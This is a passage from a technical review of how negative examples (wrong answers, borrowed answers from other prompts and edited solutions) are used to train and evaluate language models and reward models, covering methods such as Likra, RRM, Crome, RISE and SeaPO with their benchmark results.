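Hamdan and Yuret were able to vary positives and negatives separately because they trained a different model on each. Both models, which they call heads, start from the same pretrained model and differ only in a small set of added weights. The positive head learns from questions with correct answers and the negative head from questions with wrong ones. Both undergo ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so the negative head learns to imitate wrong answers. The combined system, named Likra after "likelihood ratio", scores an answer $a$ to a question $q$ by

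$$
s(a\mid q) = \log p^{+}(a\mid q) - w \log p^{-}(a\mid q)
$$

where $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ are the probabilities that the positive and negative heads give the answer, and $w$ is the weight of the negative head. Likra chooses the option with the highest score. The weight is normally 1, and when Hamdan and Yuret varied it, accuracy peaked between 0.9 and 1.

In an example with invented log-probabilities, the question is which substance is a compound. If the positive head gives "table salt" −1.0 and "salt water" −0.9, it would choose the wrong answer on its own. If the negative head gives them −1.3 and −0.6, subtracting these from the positive head's values gives scores of 0.3 and −0.3. Likra then chooses table salt, because the negative head gives salt water a higher probability as a wrong answer.

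The main benchmark was ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, most with four options. There were 6,615 questions for training and 1,172 for testing. To make a negative, Hamdan and Yuret paired a training question with one of its own wrong options, chosen at random. They also used HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text.

| Model | ARC: base | ARC: SFT | ARC: Likra | HellaSwag: base | HellaSwag: SFT | HellaSwag: Likra |
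|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.7% | 64.1% | 80.6% | 84.6% | 83.6% | 95.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

The "SFT" columns show the positive head alone. For Mistral-7B on ARC, training on thousands of correct answers added about 6 points, and the negative head added another 15. Replacing the positive head with the untrained base model gave a similar learning curve, so most of the benefit did not depend on training with positives.

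The improvement came suddenly, between 64 and 256 negative examples. Going from 64 to 128 took only eight more training updates and added nearly 15 points, while each doubling of the positive examples added less than one point to the SFT model. Hamdan and Yuret argue that so few wrong answers cannot contain much new information about the test questions, so the negatives must have helped the model use knowledge it already had.

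Their conclusion is plausible, but the slope of the curve exaggerates the value of each negative. Likra's two heads are identical before training, so with a weight of 1 every answer scores 0 and Likra has to guess, which gives an accuracy of about 25%. The SFT model starts at the base model's 60% accuracy. Some of Likra's early gain must therefore come from recovering an ability that the scoring rule had cancelled out. The final accuracies better measure what the negatives contributed.

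### Three kinds of wrong answer

Hamdan and Yuret compared near and distant negatives by training a separate negative head on each of their three grades of wrong answer, which ranged from other options for the same ARC question to unrelated text from the HellaSwag benchmark. They kept the positive head the same. More plausible wrong answers gave higher accuracy, but even unrelated text such as "is playing the piano" raised Mistral-7B's accuracy to about 70%, from 66.3% with the positive head alone. Using non-science questions from MMLU as the unrelated text gave similar results to HellaSwag.

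A further analysis measured how training changed the probability of different texts as answers to the test questions. Its negative head had been trained on wrong options from the same question.

| Text offered as the answer | Positive head | Negative head |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | rises | falls |
| Most likely wrong option | falls slightly | rises strongly |
| Answer to another ARC question | falls | rises somewhat |
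| Text from another benchmark | falls | falls |

The positive head hardly lowers the probability of the best wrong option, which is its main weakness in scoring answers. The negative head compensates by sharply raising that option's probability, so the option's final score falls far when Likra subtracts the negative head's score from the positive head's. The negative head also lowers the probability of correct answers, although its fine-tuning data contained none. It must therefore rely on a distinction between right and wrong answers that was already present in the pretrained model.

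The bottom row suggests that Likra can fail to penalize unrelated text. Both heads lower the probability of such text, and Likra subtracts one head's score from the other's, so the two changes partly cancel. If the negative head lowered the probability more than the positive head did, training would raise the score of "is playing the piano". The toy learner with only the altered negative had the same fault. ARC accuracy doesn't measure this because every wrong option was written for its own question.

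The two experiments share a bias, because the training negatives closest to the correct answer were also the ones most like the wrong answers in the test. Du and colleagues tested on word swaps, and Hamdan and Yuret tested on wrong options from the same question. Some of the advantage of the closest negatives may come from this match rather than from their closeness to the correct answer. Tests with other kinds of error, which a later section covers, can separate these two effects.

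### What the pretrained model already knew

Mistral-7B's 60% score on ARC before training depends on the test format. Hamdan and Yuret did not list the options in the prompt. They computed the probability of each answer separately, divided its logarithm by the answer's length in characters, and took the highest result. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, reports that the same untrained model also scores 60.0% with this method, but 78.6% when the prompt lists the options and the model chooses a letter.

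Likra's 81.2% is only 2.6 points above that, so changing the format alone recovers most of its gain. The comparison is rough, because the prompts contained 25 worked examples in one case and 5 in the other. It supports the view that the model already had the knowledge, but it also means that the 21-point jump is weak evidence of how much negatives can add to a model that can already see the options.

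Hiding the options makes the task harder in a way that has little to do with science. Many substances are compounds, and a model that can't see the options spreads its probability over water, sugar, carbon dioxide and others, which leaves little for "table salt". Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe this problem with a question about what a person could use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but the model prefers to say "bathtub", which isn't on the list. Their remedy is to divide the probability of an answer given the question by its probability after a short generic prompt:

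$$
\frac{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})}{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{generic prompt})}
$$

A rare phrase has a low probability in both the numerator and the denominator, so its rarity cancels, and the ratio measures how much the question raises the answer's probability. On ARC-Challenge, scoring by this ratio beat scoring by average log-probability by 2.3 to 5.0 points across four sizes of GPT-3, without any training.

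The logarithm of this ratio has the same form as Likra's score, which may explain why unrelated negatives helped. A head trained to answer science questions with lines about pianos can learn that the question doesn't help predict the answer. The probability it gives an option would then mostly reflect how common the wording is, and subtracting the logarithm of that probability would have roughly the same effect as Holtzman and colleagues' division. Unrelated text gave a gain of about 4 points over the positive head, a size consistent with this explanation. Hamdan and Yuret did not compare Likra with the simpler division method, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

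On HellaSwag, dividing by the generic probability lowered the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 77.2% to 53.5%, and Gu and colleagues found that simply dividing by length was the best correction for all 15 models they tested. Unrelated negatives should therefore help little on HellaSwag, and might do harm. Hamdan and Yuret compared the three kinds of negative only on ARC, so their results don't test this prediction.

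The format also cannot explain Likra's gain on HellaSwag with negatives from the same question. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared the two formats on 22 models without worked examples. On ARC-Challenge, average accuracy was 77.8% with the options shown and 41.5% with each scored separately. On HellaSwag, it was 34.4% with the options shown and 70.8% with each scored separately. Mistral-7B was therefore already being tested in the more favourable format for HellaSwag, with each option scored separately, when Likra raised its accuracy from 83.2% to 96.3%.

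Part of that rise might come from a shortcut, with Likra distinguishing machine-written endings from human ones. Holtzman and colleagues report that a language model generated the benchmark's candidate continuations, a second model filtered them, and people verified them. The training set has 39,905 questions, enough text that a negative head could learn the generator's style. Testing Likra on wrong endings written by people would show whether it had learned anything more general.

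### Why borrowed negatives hurt one model and helped the other

The most important difference between the experiments is probably what happens when training on the negatives doesn't help with the test. In Likra, a negative head that gives every option the same score has no effect on the choice. If it gave both "table salt" and "salt water" −1.2 in the earlier example, their scores would be 0.2 and 0.3, and Likra would choose salt water, as the positive head does alone. The positive head never trains on the negatives, so they cannot damage it. Du and colleagues had a single model that used the same weights for every question, so harmful training on the borrowed questions could overwrite what it knew.

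The test format also matters. In a multiple-choice question, the model picks the best option, so a general tendency to accept answers raises every option's score and cancels out. In a yes-or-no question, the model judges a single statement, so the same tendency leads it to accept false ones. Du and colleagues could have removed this effect by showing the model a true question and its altered version together and asking which one fits the picture. To pass, the model would only need to score the true question slightly higher, even if it would say yes to both when asked separately.

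The two studies also borrowed differently. Du and colleagues paired a question with a new image, while Hamdan and Yuret paired an answer with a new question. An answer such as "reduce the energy requirements" is rarely correct for another question, so borrowing may produce more false negatives with images. These are unlikely to have caused the collapse, however, given the high rate of "yes" answers. The models also differed in size, with 3 billion parameters in one study and about 7 billion in the other, and no experiment has separated the effect of modality from these other differences.

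These differences limit what either result implies for a reasoning model, which has to write its own solution. Likra only ranks answers it is given, and Hamdan and Yuret acknowledge that its two heads make it hard to generate text. One likely reason is that the ratio of the two heads' probabilities can be high even when both are tiny. A string to which the positive head assigns a probability of one in a billion scores well if the negative head assigns it a probability a thousand times lower. This rarely matters with four sensible options, but searching all possible texts for the highest ratio could produce nonsense. Hamdan and Yuret suggest using Likra to check candidate answers and detect false statements, which is closer to what a reward model does than to writing a solution.

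## When answers to other prompts are useful in preference training

Standard training doesn't require a reward model to use the prompt. Both answers in a preference pair normally respond to the same prompt, so both are on topic, and the model can often pick the better one from the answers alone. If 80% of the chosen answers are the longer ones, a model that only counts words is right 80% of the time. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that about 60% of the chosen answers in a collection of 700,000 pairs were longer than the rejected ones. Bold type, bullet points, a polite tone and stock opening phrases can become shortcuts in the same way. A language model trained to maximize the scores from such a reward model then learns to write long, heavily formatted answers.

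An answer borrowed from another prompt can show that a reward model relies on a shortcut, such as length. Suppose the prompt is the kennel problem, and the two answers are a short correct solution and a long, neatly formatted text about Brad and Jeff. Such a model scores the borrowed text higher, and training can then correct the error. Borrowed questions ruined the picture model of Du and colleagues, but a developer can add borrowed answers to a reward model's ordinary pairs without replacing those pairs.

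### Borrowed answers as rejections

Liu and colleagues assume that a preference label depends only on how well each answer serves the prompt and on *artifacts*, which are properties of the answers, such as length and format, that don't depend on the prompt. The reward model should use only the first, but ordinary pairs can't always separate the two. If the better answer is always the longer one, a model that rewards quality and a model that rewards length fit the data equally well. Moving an answer to a different prompt separates quality from length, because the answer stays the same length but is no longer relevant.

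Their method, RRM (for "robust reward model"), builds new pairs in four steps:

1. Shuffle the dataset twice, so that each prompt gets two random partner examples. Each partner contributes its chosen and its rejected answer, which makes six answers, two of the prompt's own and four borrowed.
2. Pair the six answers in every possible way under the original prompt. This gives 15 pairs, including the original one, which keeps its label.
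3. In the eight pairs that set one of the prompt's own answers against a borrowed one, mark the prompt's own answer as chosen, even if annotators had originally rejected it.
4. Label the six pairs of borrowed answers as ties.

In the eight mixed pairs, half of the chosen answers and half of the rejected ones are former winners, so the label can no longer be predicted from length or any other artifact, known or unknown.

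Many of the new pairs are too easy to teach anything, so Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary reward model and ran it on half of them. They kept the pairs where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2, with a tie labelled 0.5. This meant keeping a mixed pair only if the model gave the prompt's own answer at most an 80% chance of winning. They kept about 1.7 million of 4.9 million pairs. In the final training data, the chosen answers were on average shorter than the rejected ones, probably because the filter favoured pairs in which the ordinary model had wrongly preferred a long answer.

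Both reward models started from Gemma-2-9b-it, an open model with 9 billion parameters. RewardBench, the test in the table below, measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt.

| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77% | 96.51% |
| Chat Hard | 51.54% | 65.57% |
| Safety | 78.54% | 83.90% |
| Reasoning | 94.58% | 90.62% |
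| Average | 80.61% | 84.15% |

Most of the gain came from Chat Hard, a part of the benchmark that includes trick pairs in which the rejected answer responds fluently to a slightly different instruction. The test therefore partly resembles the borrowed negatives used in training. Accuracy on reasoning fell by 4 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and coding, which would explain why accuracy on reasoning didn't rise, but not why it fell.

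They then used each reward model to train a copy of Gemma-2-9b-it with DPO. The copy generated five answers to each prompt, and the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed the pair. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.46% with the ordinary reward model to 52.49% with RRM. The uncorrected win rate rose only from 41.07% to 43.31%, while the average answer shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. ODIN, an earlier method that removes only the effect of length, reached a length-corrected win rate of 48.29%, so much of the benefit comes from removing that effect.

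In a further test, Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a random 10% of the chosen answers and retrained both reward models. Each model then picked the best of 8 or 64 answers, some of which began with the same phrase. RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did, although nothing in its training identified the phrase as an artifact.

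### What a tie teaches

A rejection and a tie push the scores in different ways. Let $\Delta$ be the score of one answer minus the score of the other. The usual loss for a rejection, $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, keeps falling as the chosen answer pulls ahead. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use this loss for a tie:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\right]
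$$

This term is smallest when the two scores are equal, and its derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}$. (The paper's combined training loss puts an extra minus sign before this term. Taken literally, that sign would drive the scores apart, contrary to the stated aim.) Suppose a reward model scores two answers about Brad and Jeff under the kennel prompt and gives the one with bullet points 2 points more. The term pushes the difference down with a strength of 0.38, and this push falls to zero when the scores are equal.

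Training a model to reject answers borrowed from other prompts can leave its preference for bullet points intact, because the model can lower the scores of all borrowed answers by the same amount and still score a bulleted one above a plain one. Training it to treat the two as tied removes that difference.

However, it does so only for irrelevant answers. Srivastava and colleagues explain that their ties teach the model to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant to the prompt. A model could therefore learn to ignore bullet points in irrelevant texts about Brad and Jeff and still overrate them in solutions to the kennel problem. Experiments would be needed to find out whether it also learns to ignore them in relevant answers.

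In RRM, the ties made little difference. When Liu and colleagues left them out, the length-corrected win rate fell from 52.49% to 51.73%, and the score on MT-Bench, where a judge model grades conversations out of 10, rose from 8.31 to 8.44. The eight mixed pairs had already balanced the artifacts, which may be why the ties had so little effect.

### Crome

Srivastava and colleagues' own method, Crome, uses irrelevant prompts only for ties and makes its rejected answers by editing. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, first lists five attributes that determine the quality of an answer. For a prompt requesting a table of two causes of global warming, it listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. Format matters here because the user asked for a table, so a developer can't assume that formatting is a shortcut for all prompts.

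Gemini then rewrites answers along one attribute at a time. It improves the rejected answer or damages the chosen one, and each rewrite forms a pair with its original. These edits usually change other things too. For example, a more complete answer is usually longer, so the edited pairs could teach the model to reward length again. To counter this, Crome places both original and edited pairs under an unrelated prompt and labels them as ties. After a filter like RRM's, the training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original 60,000 pairs.

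The next table compares three reward models that Srivastava and colleagues trained from Gemma-2-9b-it on the same original pairs. reWordBench is a version of RewardBench with changes that should not affect which answer is judged better, such as paraphrases, typing errors and added quotation marks. Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from its description because its makers had not released it.

| Reward model | RewardBench average | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
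|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.22% | 77.48% | 85.88% | 59.97% |
| RRM | 82.54% | 74.70% | 87.27% | 64.68% |
| Crome | 87.84% | 87.14% | 94.39% | 72.71% |

On held-out pairs from the training collection, the three models were nearly equal, at 74.55%, 75.20% and 74.02%, so an ordinary validation set would not have revealed the difference in robustness. RRM still did better than Crome in some tests. On Chat Hard, for example, RRM reached 69.15% and Crome 65.83% when the models scored one answer at a time instead of comparing two.

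Part of Crome's lead over RRM on reWordBench comes from its editor. The lead shrank from 8.0 to 3.2 points when Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with the open model Gemma-3-27B as the editor. RRM doesn't use an editor and needs only a shuffled dataset.

The ablations show that Crome, unlike RRM, depends on its ties. The version with edits alone was less robust than every version that added ties. Ties under irrelevant prompts gave the best average on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best results came from ties between two relevant answers, after Gemini had rewritten one to match the other's content while keeping its own style. This fits the limitation of irrelevant prompts, since only a tie between relevant answers directly teaches the model to ignore style in a relevant answer. The rewriting is imperfect, though, and a pair whose content still differs is wrongly labeled a tie.

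### Comparing answers under their own prompts

Another approach compares answers from different prompts without moving them. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Preference Optimization*, extend DPO by comparing every chosen answer in a batch with every rejected answer in it. With eight prompts in a batch, DPO makes 8 comparisons and their method makes 64. Each comparison gets a weight that depends on how similar the two prompts are:

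$$
\omega_{ij} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-d_{ik}/\tau}}, \qquad
s_{ij} = \omega_{ij}\,\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,j}\mid x_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,j}\mid x_j)}\right]
$$

Here $y_{w,i}$ is the chosen answer to prompt $x_i$ and $y_{l,j}$ is the rejected answer to prompt $x_j$. The loss is the average of $-\log\sigma(s_{ij})$. The distance $d_{ij}$ is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two prompts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small language model uses to represent their meaning. The paper's formula sets the distance equal to the similarity, which would favour unrelated prompts, but the published code subtracts the similarity from 1. The temperature $\tau$ sets how fast the weight falls with distance.

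Yin and colleagues used $\tau = 0.5$ for paired data. An example batch might contain the kennel problem, a problem about cats whose similarity to it is 0.8, and six prompts whose similarity to it is 0. With this $\tau$, the comparison between the correct kennel solution and its own rejected answer gets 40% of the weight, the comparison with the rejected cat solution gets 27%, and the comparisons with the other six rejected answers get about 5% each.

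Each log-ratio uses its own answer's prompt, so the method never shows the model an answer that doesn't fit its prompt and can't teach relevance. In the theory behind DPO, an answer's reward is its scaled log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when both answers share a prompt, but otherwise it leaves an unknown offset. Yin and colleagues assume that the term is nearly equal for similar prompts, and they give little weight to pairs with dissimilar prompts.

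They tested the weights by training Mistral-7B on dialogues and asking GPT-4 to compare its answers with the preferred answers in the dataset.

| Comparisons in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Same prompt only (DPO) | 72.26% |
| All prompts, equal weights | 68.36% |
| All prompts, 80% of the weight on the same prompt | 69.92% |
| All prompts, weighted by similarity | 78.52% |

Yin and colleagues conclude that not all pairs of prompts make useful comparisons. In a test on 256 prompts, equal weights produced ten fewer wins than DPO, and similarity weights produced sixteen more. With so few prompts, chance could account for much of either difference. Other tests make the gain from similarity weights more credible. On the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, the win rate rose from 30.84% with DPO to 38.88%, and on dialogues LLaMA2-13B improved from 63.28% to 72.66%.

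The reason for the gain is less certain. Each weight also multiplies $\beta$, so the variants differ in how far they let the model drift from the reference model as well as in which prompts they compare. DPO did better at $\beta = 0.1$ than at 0.5 or 0.8, and Yin and colleagues did not try a lower value. A DPO run with a smaller $\beta$ would show how much of the improvement comes from the similar prompts.

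### Cross-prompt comparisons with real labels

RRM labels an answer taken from another prompt as worse without anyone reading it. In *cross-prompt annotation*, by contrast, an annotator reads two prompts, each with its own answer, and judges which answer is better for its prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the Bradley-Terry model does not require the two answers to share a prompt, and that mixing prompts can make the labels more accurate.

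Sun and colleagues start from the fact that annotators make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. Suppose the probability of a correct label is $\sigma(k\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in quality and $k$ the annotator's skill, and that the quality of answers to one prompt follows a normal distribution. Annotators then label 67.5% of pairs correctly if $k^2$ times the variance of that distribution is 1, and 72.5% if it is 2. Drawing the answers from different prompts adds the variation between prompts to the variation within them. If the two are equal, the variance doubles, which raises accuracy by 5 points in this example. They prove that mixing prompts never lowers expected accuracy for a broad class of symmetric, single-peaked distributions.

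To test this, they had six language models write answers to prompts from two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They treated an existing reward model's scores as the true standard and used them to simulate an annotator's labels, adding errors at the rate above. They trained each new reward model on 40,000 labels and used it to pick the best of 500 answers to each test prompt. The models trained on cross-prompt comparisons picked answers with higher true scores.

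The benefit of cross-prompt comparisons depended on how much the answers to one prompt differed in quality. Sun and colleagues generated ten answers per prompt and built pairs from either the two middle-ranked answers or the best and the worst. With the middle-ranked pairs, same-prompt training often produced a reward model of little use, and cross-prompt comparisons helped substantially. With the best and the worst, cross-prompt comparisons made little difference and did no evident harm. Two randomly drawn answers were on average about as close in quality as the middle-ranked pair, so pairs this similar are probably common in practice.

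The simulation assumes that an annotator compares answers to different prompts as reliably as answers to the same prompt. A program that scores every answer can do this easily. A person might struggle to decide whether a mediocre proof is better than a good recipe, and the extra errors could cancel the gain.

Even a program's scores may not be comparable across prompts. If a reward model adds 100 points to every answer about the kennel, its loss on same-prompt pairs and its ranking of those answers stay the same, because only differences count. But a developer who keeps the highest-scoring 30% of a mixed dataset would keep every kennel answer. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested a remedy on answers that people had rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. They trained three versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model. The first learned only the differences between answers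 to the same prompt, the second also learned to match each prompt's average rating, and the third received the averages of the wrong prompts.

Each version selected 30% of the answers to 1,123 new prompts. People had rated the answers chosen by the version with correct averages 0.118 points higher than those chosen by the version without averages, and 0.111 points higher than those chosen by the version with misassigned averages. Information about quality across prompts therefore helped only when it was correct. The version without averages was the best at ranking answers to the same prompt, with an accuracy of 76.1% against 75.3%. A developer who only needs to rank answers to one prompt may gain nothing from comparisons across prompts if the same-prompt labels are already good.

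### When borrowed answers teach only relevance

RRM's balancing removes length as a clue because a borrowed answer is as likely to be long as the prompt's own answer. The same reasoning applies to any property an answer keeps when it is paired with another prompt, including whether its arithmetic is correct. The toy example, which scores topic as 3 or 0 and correctness as 1 or 0, illustrates this. RRM's mixed pairs come in four kinds, and each kind pushes the feature weights by the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's.

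| Own answer (chosen) | Borrowed answer (rejected) | Push on topic | Push on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | +3 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | +3 | +1 |
| Wrong | Right | +3 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | +3 | 0 |

At the start of training, when all pairs count equally, their effects on correctness cancel and the model learns only to prefer answers on the topic. The filter can make this worse. If a model already rewards both relevance and correctness, the margin is smallest when the prompt's own answer is wrong and the borrowed one is right. The filter is therefore most likely to keep such pairs, which train the model against correctness. This may be why RRM lost 4 points on reasoning in Liu and colleagues' experiment, though this explanation simplifies the reward model to a weighted sum of two features. RRM gained 1.4 points on reasoning when Srivastava and colleagues trained it on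 other data, so the loss is not inevitable.

RRM also assumes that an answer that annotators rejected is still acceptable for its prompt. If the prompt asks for help with a crime, the rejected answer may be the one that complies. A refusal borrowed from another dangerous request would be better, but the rule marks it as the negative, so it becomes a false negative. RRM's safety score rose 5.4 points in the original experiment but fell 2.8 points in Srivastava and colleagues' comparison.

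Answers to other prompts are most useful for training a reward model that relies on artifacts, provided that they are worse than the prompt's own answers and that the data still includes ordinary pairs to teach the model what makes an answer good. Once a model reliably recognizes irrelevant answers, more of them add little. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared nine scorers and found that the one that penalized mismatched prompts most heavily was not the best at selecting helpful answers. To learn finer distinctions, such as that the answer to a question about a kennel is 147 kilograms and not 141, a model needs pairs in which both answers are relevant to the prompt.

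## Making negatives by editing correct text

A short program or a language model can turn almost any correct solution into a wrong one by changing some of its words. The resulting negative example keeps the original's topic, length and format.

### The editing procedure

The editor first finds the words that decide the answer, such as a quantity, a name or an operator, and changes one of them. It then checks that the text still reads naturally and is now wrong. Here are some edits to statements about the kennel.

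| Kind of edit | Correct text | Edited text |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | The German Shepherds eat 15 kilograms a day. | The Bulldogs eat 15 kilograms a day. |
| Number | 21 × 7 = 147 | 21 × 7 = 174 |
| Relation | The German Shepherds eat more than the Bulldogs. | The German Shepherds eat less than the Bulldogs. |
| Negation | The daily total includes the Bulldogs. | The daily total does not include the Bulldogs. |
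| Operator | 15 + 6 = 21 | 15 − 6 = 9 |
| Order of terms | 15 + 6 = 21 | 6 + 15 = 21 |

The last edit produces a false negative, because addition gives the same result in either order. Replacing "German Shepherds" with "Alsatians", another name for the breed, would produce one too.

A calculator can confirm that an arithmetic edit worked, but comparing the final answer with the key is not enough. If the editor changes 15 + 6 = 21 to 15 − 6 = 9 but leaves the last line as 21 × 7 = 147, the solution still passes as correct. If the editor carries the 9 forward, the solution ends in 9 × 7 = 63, and the later steps follow from the one mistake, as they often do in wrong solutions written by people or models. A person or a second model needs to check edits to text without arithmetic.

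### From swapped relations to soft negatives

*MERIt* (Jiao, Guo and colleagues, 2022) prepares language models for multiple-choice logic questions using edited text from unlabelled Wikipedia articles. Its program picks two entities that appear in the same sentence, such as a film director and an actress, and uses that sentence as the correct option. Other sentences that connect the two, perhaps through a film they both worked on, become the context.

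To make a wrong option, the program takes a sentence about another pair of people and replaces their names with the original two. The names then match the context, and only the relation between them is wrong. If the program used an unedited sentence drawn at random from another article, the model could reject it just by noticing that it names different people.

This edit created a new shortcut. The correct option was a real sentence, while the edited one was often factually false, so a model could use general knowledge to pick the true sentence without reading the context. To counter this, Jiao and colleagues added examples in which they replaced names in the context and both options with names from other articles. General knowledge no longer helped, because the correct option was now factually false too.

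They tested the method on ReClor, a set of questions from graduate admission exams. The language model RoBERTa averaged 55.6% over five runs without the extra training, 57.9% with the edited negatives alone, and 59.6% with the replaced names added. The main ablations did not include randomly drawn sentences as negatives, so the case against using them depends on the argument about names.

In *Enhancing Semantics in Multimodal Chain of Thought via Soft Negative Sampling*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) edited the explanations that a model learns to write before answering science questions, many of which come with pictures. Their program negates a statement or changes a number, a direction, a unit or an answer option. For example, changing "36°C" to "36°F" turns a hot day into a nearly freezing one.

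They call the results *soft negatives* because the edited text stays close to the correct text, and training does not push it arbitrarily far away. Let $h$ be the vector that represents the model's own explanation, $h^+$ the correct one and $h^-$ the edited one. The loss penalizes the model unless

$$
0.1 \le \cos(h, h^+) - \cos(h, h^-) \le 0.3
$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors. The model's explanation must be closer to the correct text than to the edited text, but only by a limited amount.

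On the ScienceQA benchmark, a model with 223 million parameters scored 87.46%, compared with 84.91% for an earlier system of the same size and similar design. Leaving out number edits lowered the score by 0.3 points, and leaving out direction, unit or option edits lowered it by between 1.2 and 1.8 points each. Reusing the same edited texts in every pass through the data, instead of generating new random ones, lowered it by 1.9 points. Variety therefore mattered at least as much as any single kind of edit, although Zheng and colleagues used only one random seed.

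### RISE

RISE, a method from *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), has the model being trained edit its own solutions. An analysis of Qwen2-7B's errors on MATH, a set of competition problems, motivated the method. About three quarters of the errors were small slips within a step, such as a miscalculation, a wrong substitution or a missing term. GPT-4o classified the errors, and a manual check of 50 cases found 46 classified correctly.

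RISE builds its training data as follows:

1. The model writes five solutions to each of about 9,000 problems. If it produces both a correct and an incorrect solution to a problem, one of each forms a sampled pair.
2. The same model edits each step of the correct solution. The instruction names a kind of error and tells the model not to mention the mistake. The model replaces, swaps or deletes around ten tokens.
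3. A filter discards edits that change too much of the step.
4. Each sampled pair joins one edited pair from the same problem for Qwen2, or three for Llama 3.1. Qwen2-7B trained on about 4,500 samples in total.

Xu, Yu and colleagues want the errors to fall on pivotal tokens, and argue that the model itself can best find tokens that are both critical and easy to get wrong. However, RISE does not check that an edited step is wrong. The researchers reason that almost any change to a number or symbol makes a solution wrong, but one of their five instructions to the model is to swap two terms. Every step of the kennel solution is a sum or a product, so swapping the two terms in any step would leave that step correct.

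An edited pair concentrates DPO on the error. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If the chosen text $y_w$ and the rejected text $y_l$ first differ at token $k$, everything earlier cancels:

$$
\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} = \sum_{t\ge k}\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_{t\ge k}\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x, y_{l,<t})
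$$

An edited pair such as 15 + 6 = 21 and 15 − 6 = 9 first differs at the operator, so training starts to distinguish the two steps there. A sampled pair may differ from the first word, so its gradient also covers differences in wording unrelated to the error.

Because the edited text closely resembles the original, words after the edit often appear in both versions. Training then raises their probability in one context and lowers it in a nearly identical one, which can make the correct step less likely. The DPO loss does not prevent this, so RISE adds a small imitation term whenever the correct text becomes less likely than under the reference model. Without this term, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.5 points.

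| Training | Qwen2-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2-7B, MATH | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 52.2% | 84.0% | 48.3% |
| Sampled pairs only | 88.3% | 58.2% | 86.8% | 49.9% |
| Edited pairs only | 88.0% | 58.1% | 86.6% | 50.3% |
| Both (RISE) | 88.4% | 59.9% | 87.9% | 51.0% |

Edited pairs alone did about as well as sampled pairs alone. Combining them added 1.7 points on MATH for Qwen2 and 1.1 for Llama, compared with sampled pairs alone. Some of the gain might come from the extra data, because the combined runs had at least twice as many pairs and no run matched that number with sampled pairs alone. But more data did not always help. Accuracy fell when Qwen2 received more than one edited pair per problem. On the newer Qwen2.5-7B, RISE scored 75.06% on MATH and sampled pairs alone scored 75.00%.

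Supervised fine-tuning on only the correct solutions, without negatives, raised Qwen2-7B to 87.8% on GSM8K and 59.1% on MATH, within a point of RISE on both. The methods differed much more on HumanEval, a programming test, where fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 43.9% to 31.1% and RISE raised it to 47.5%. Ordinary DPO with sampled pairs also avoided the drop, scoring 45.1%, so most of the protection came from preference training rather than the edits.

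The kind of error seems to have mattered little. A random mixture of the five kinds gave 59.9% on MATH, and mixtures dominated by one kind gave 58.6 to 59.0%. Prompting the model only to introduce an error gave 59.7%.

### SeaPO

A sampled negative may also be as good as the chosen answer. *SeaPO* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by making the rejected answer worse on purpose. The model in training rewrites a good answer to include a selected type of error, which can be a mistake of fact or calculation, a flaw in logic, or a hallucination (invented information).

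The experiments used about 64,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions with answers from several models. Training mainly used KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from answers labeled desirable or undesirable and does not need pairs. The comparison model was trained the same way on UltraFeedback's own negatives, which are other models' answers to the same prompt. The table includes TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions.

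| Model | MATH, original negatives | MATH, edited | GSM8K, original negatives | GSM8K, edited | TruthfulQA, original negatives | TruthfulQA, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.8% | 30.9% | 56.4% | 64.1% | 31.5% | 39.3% |
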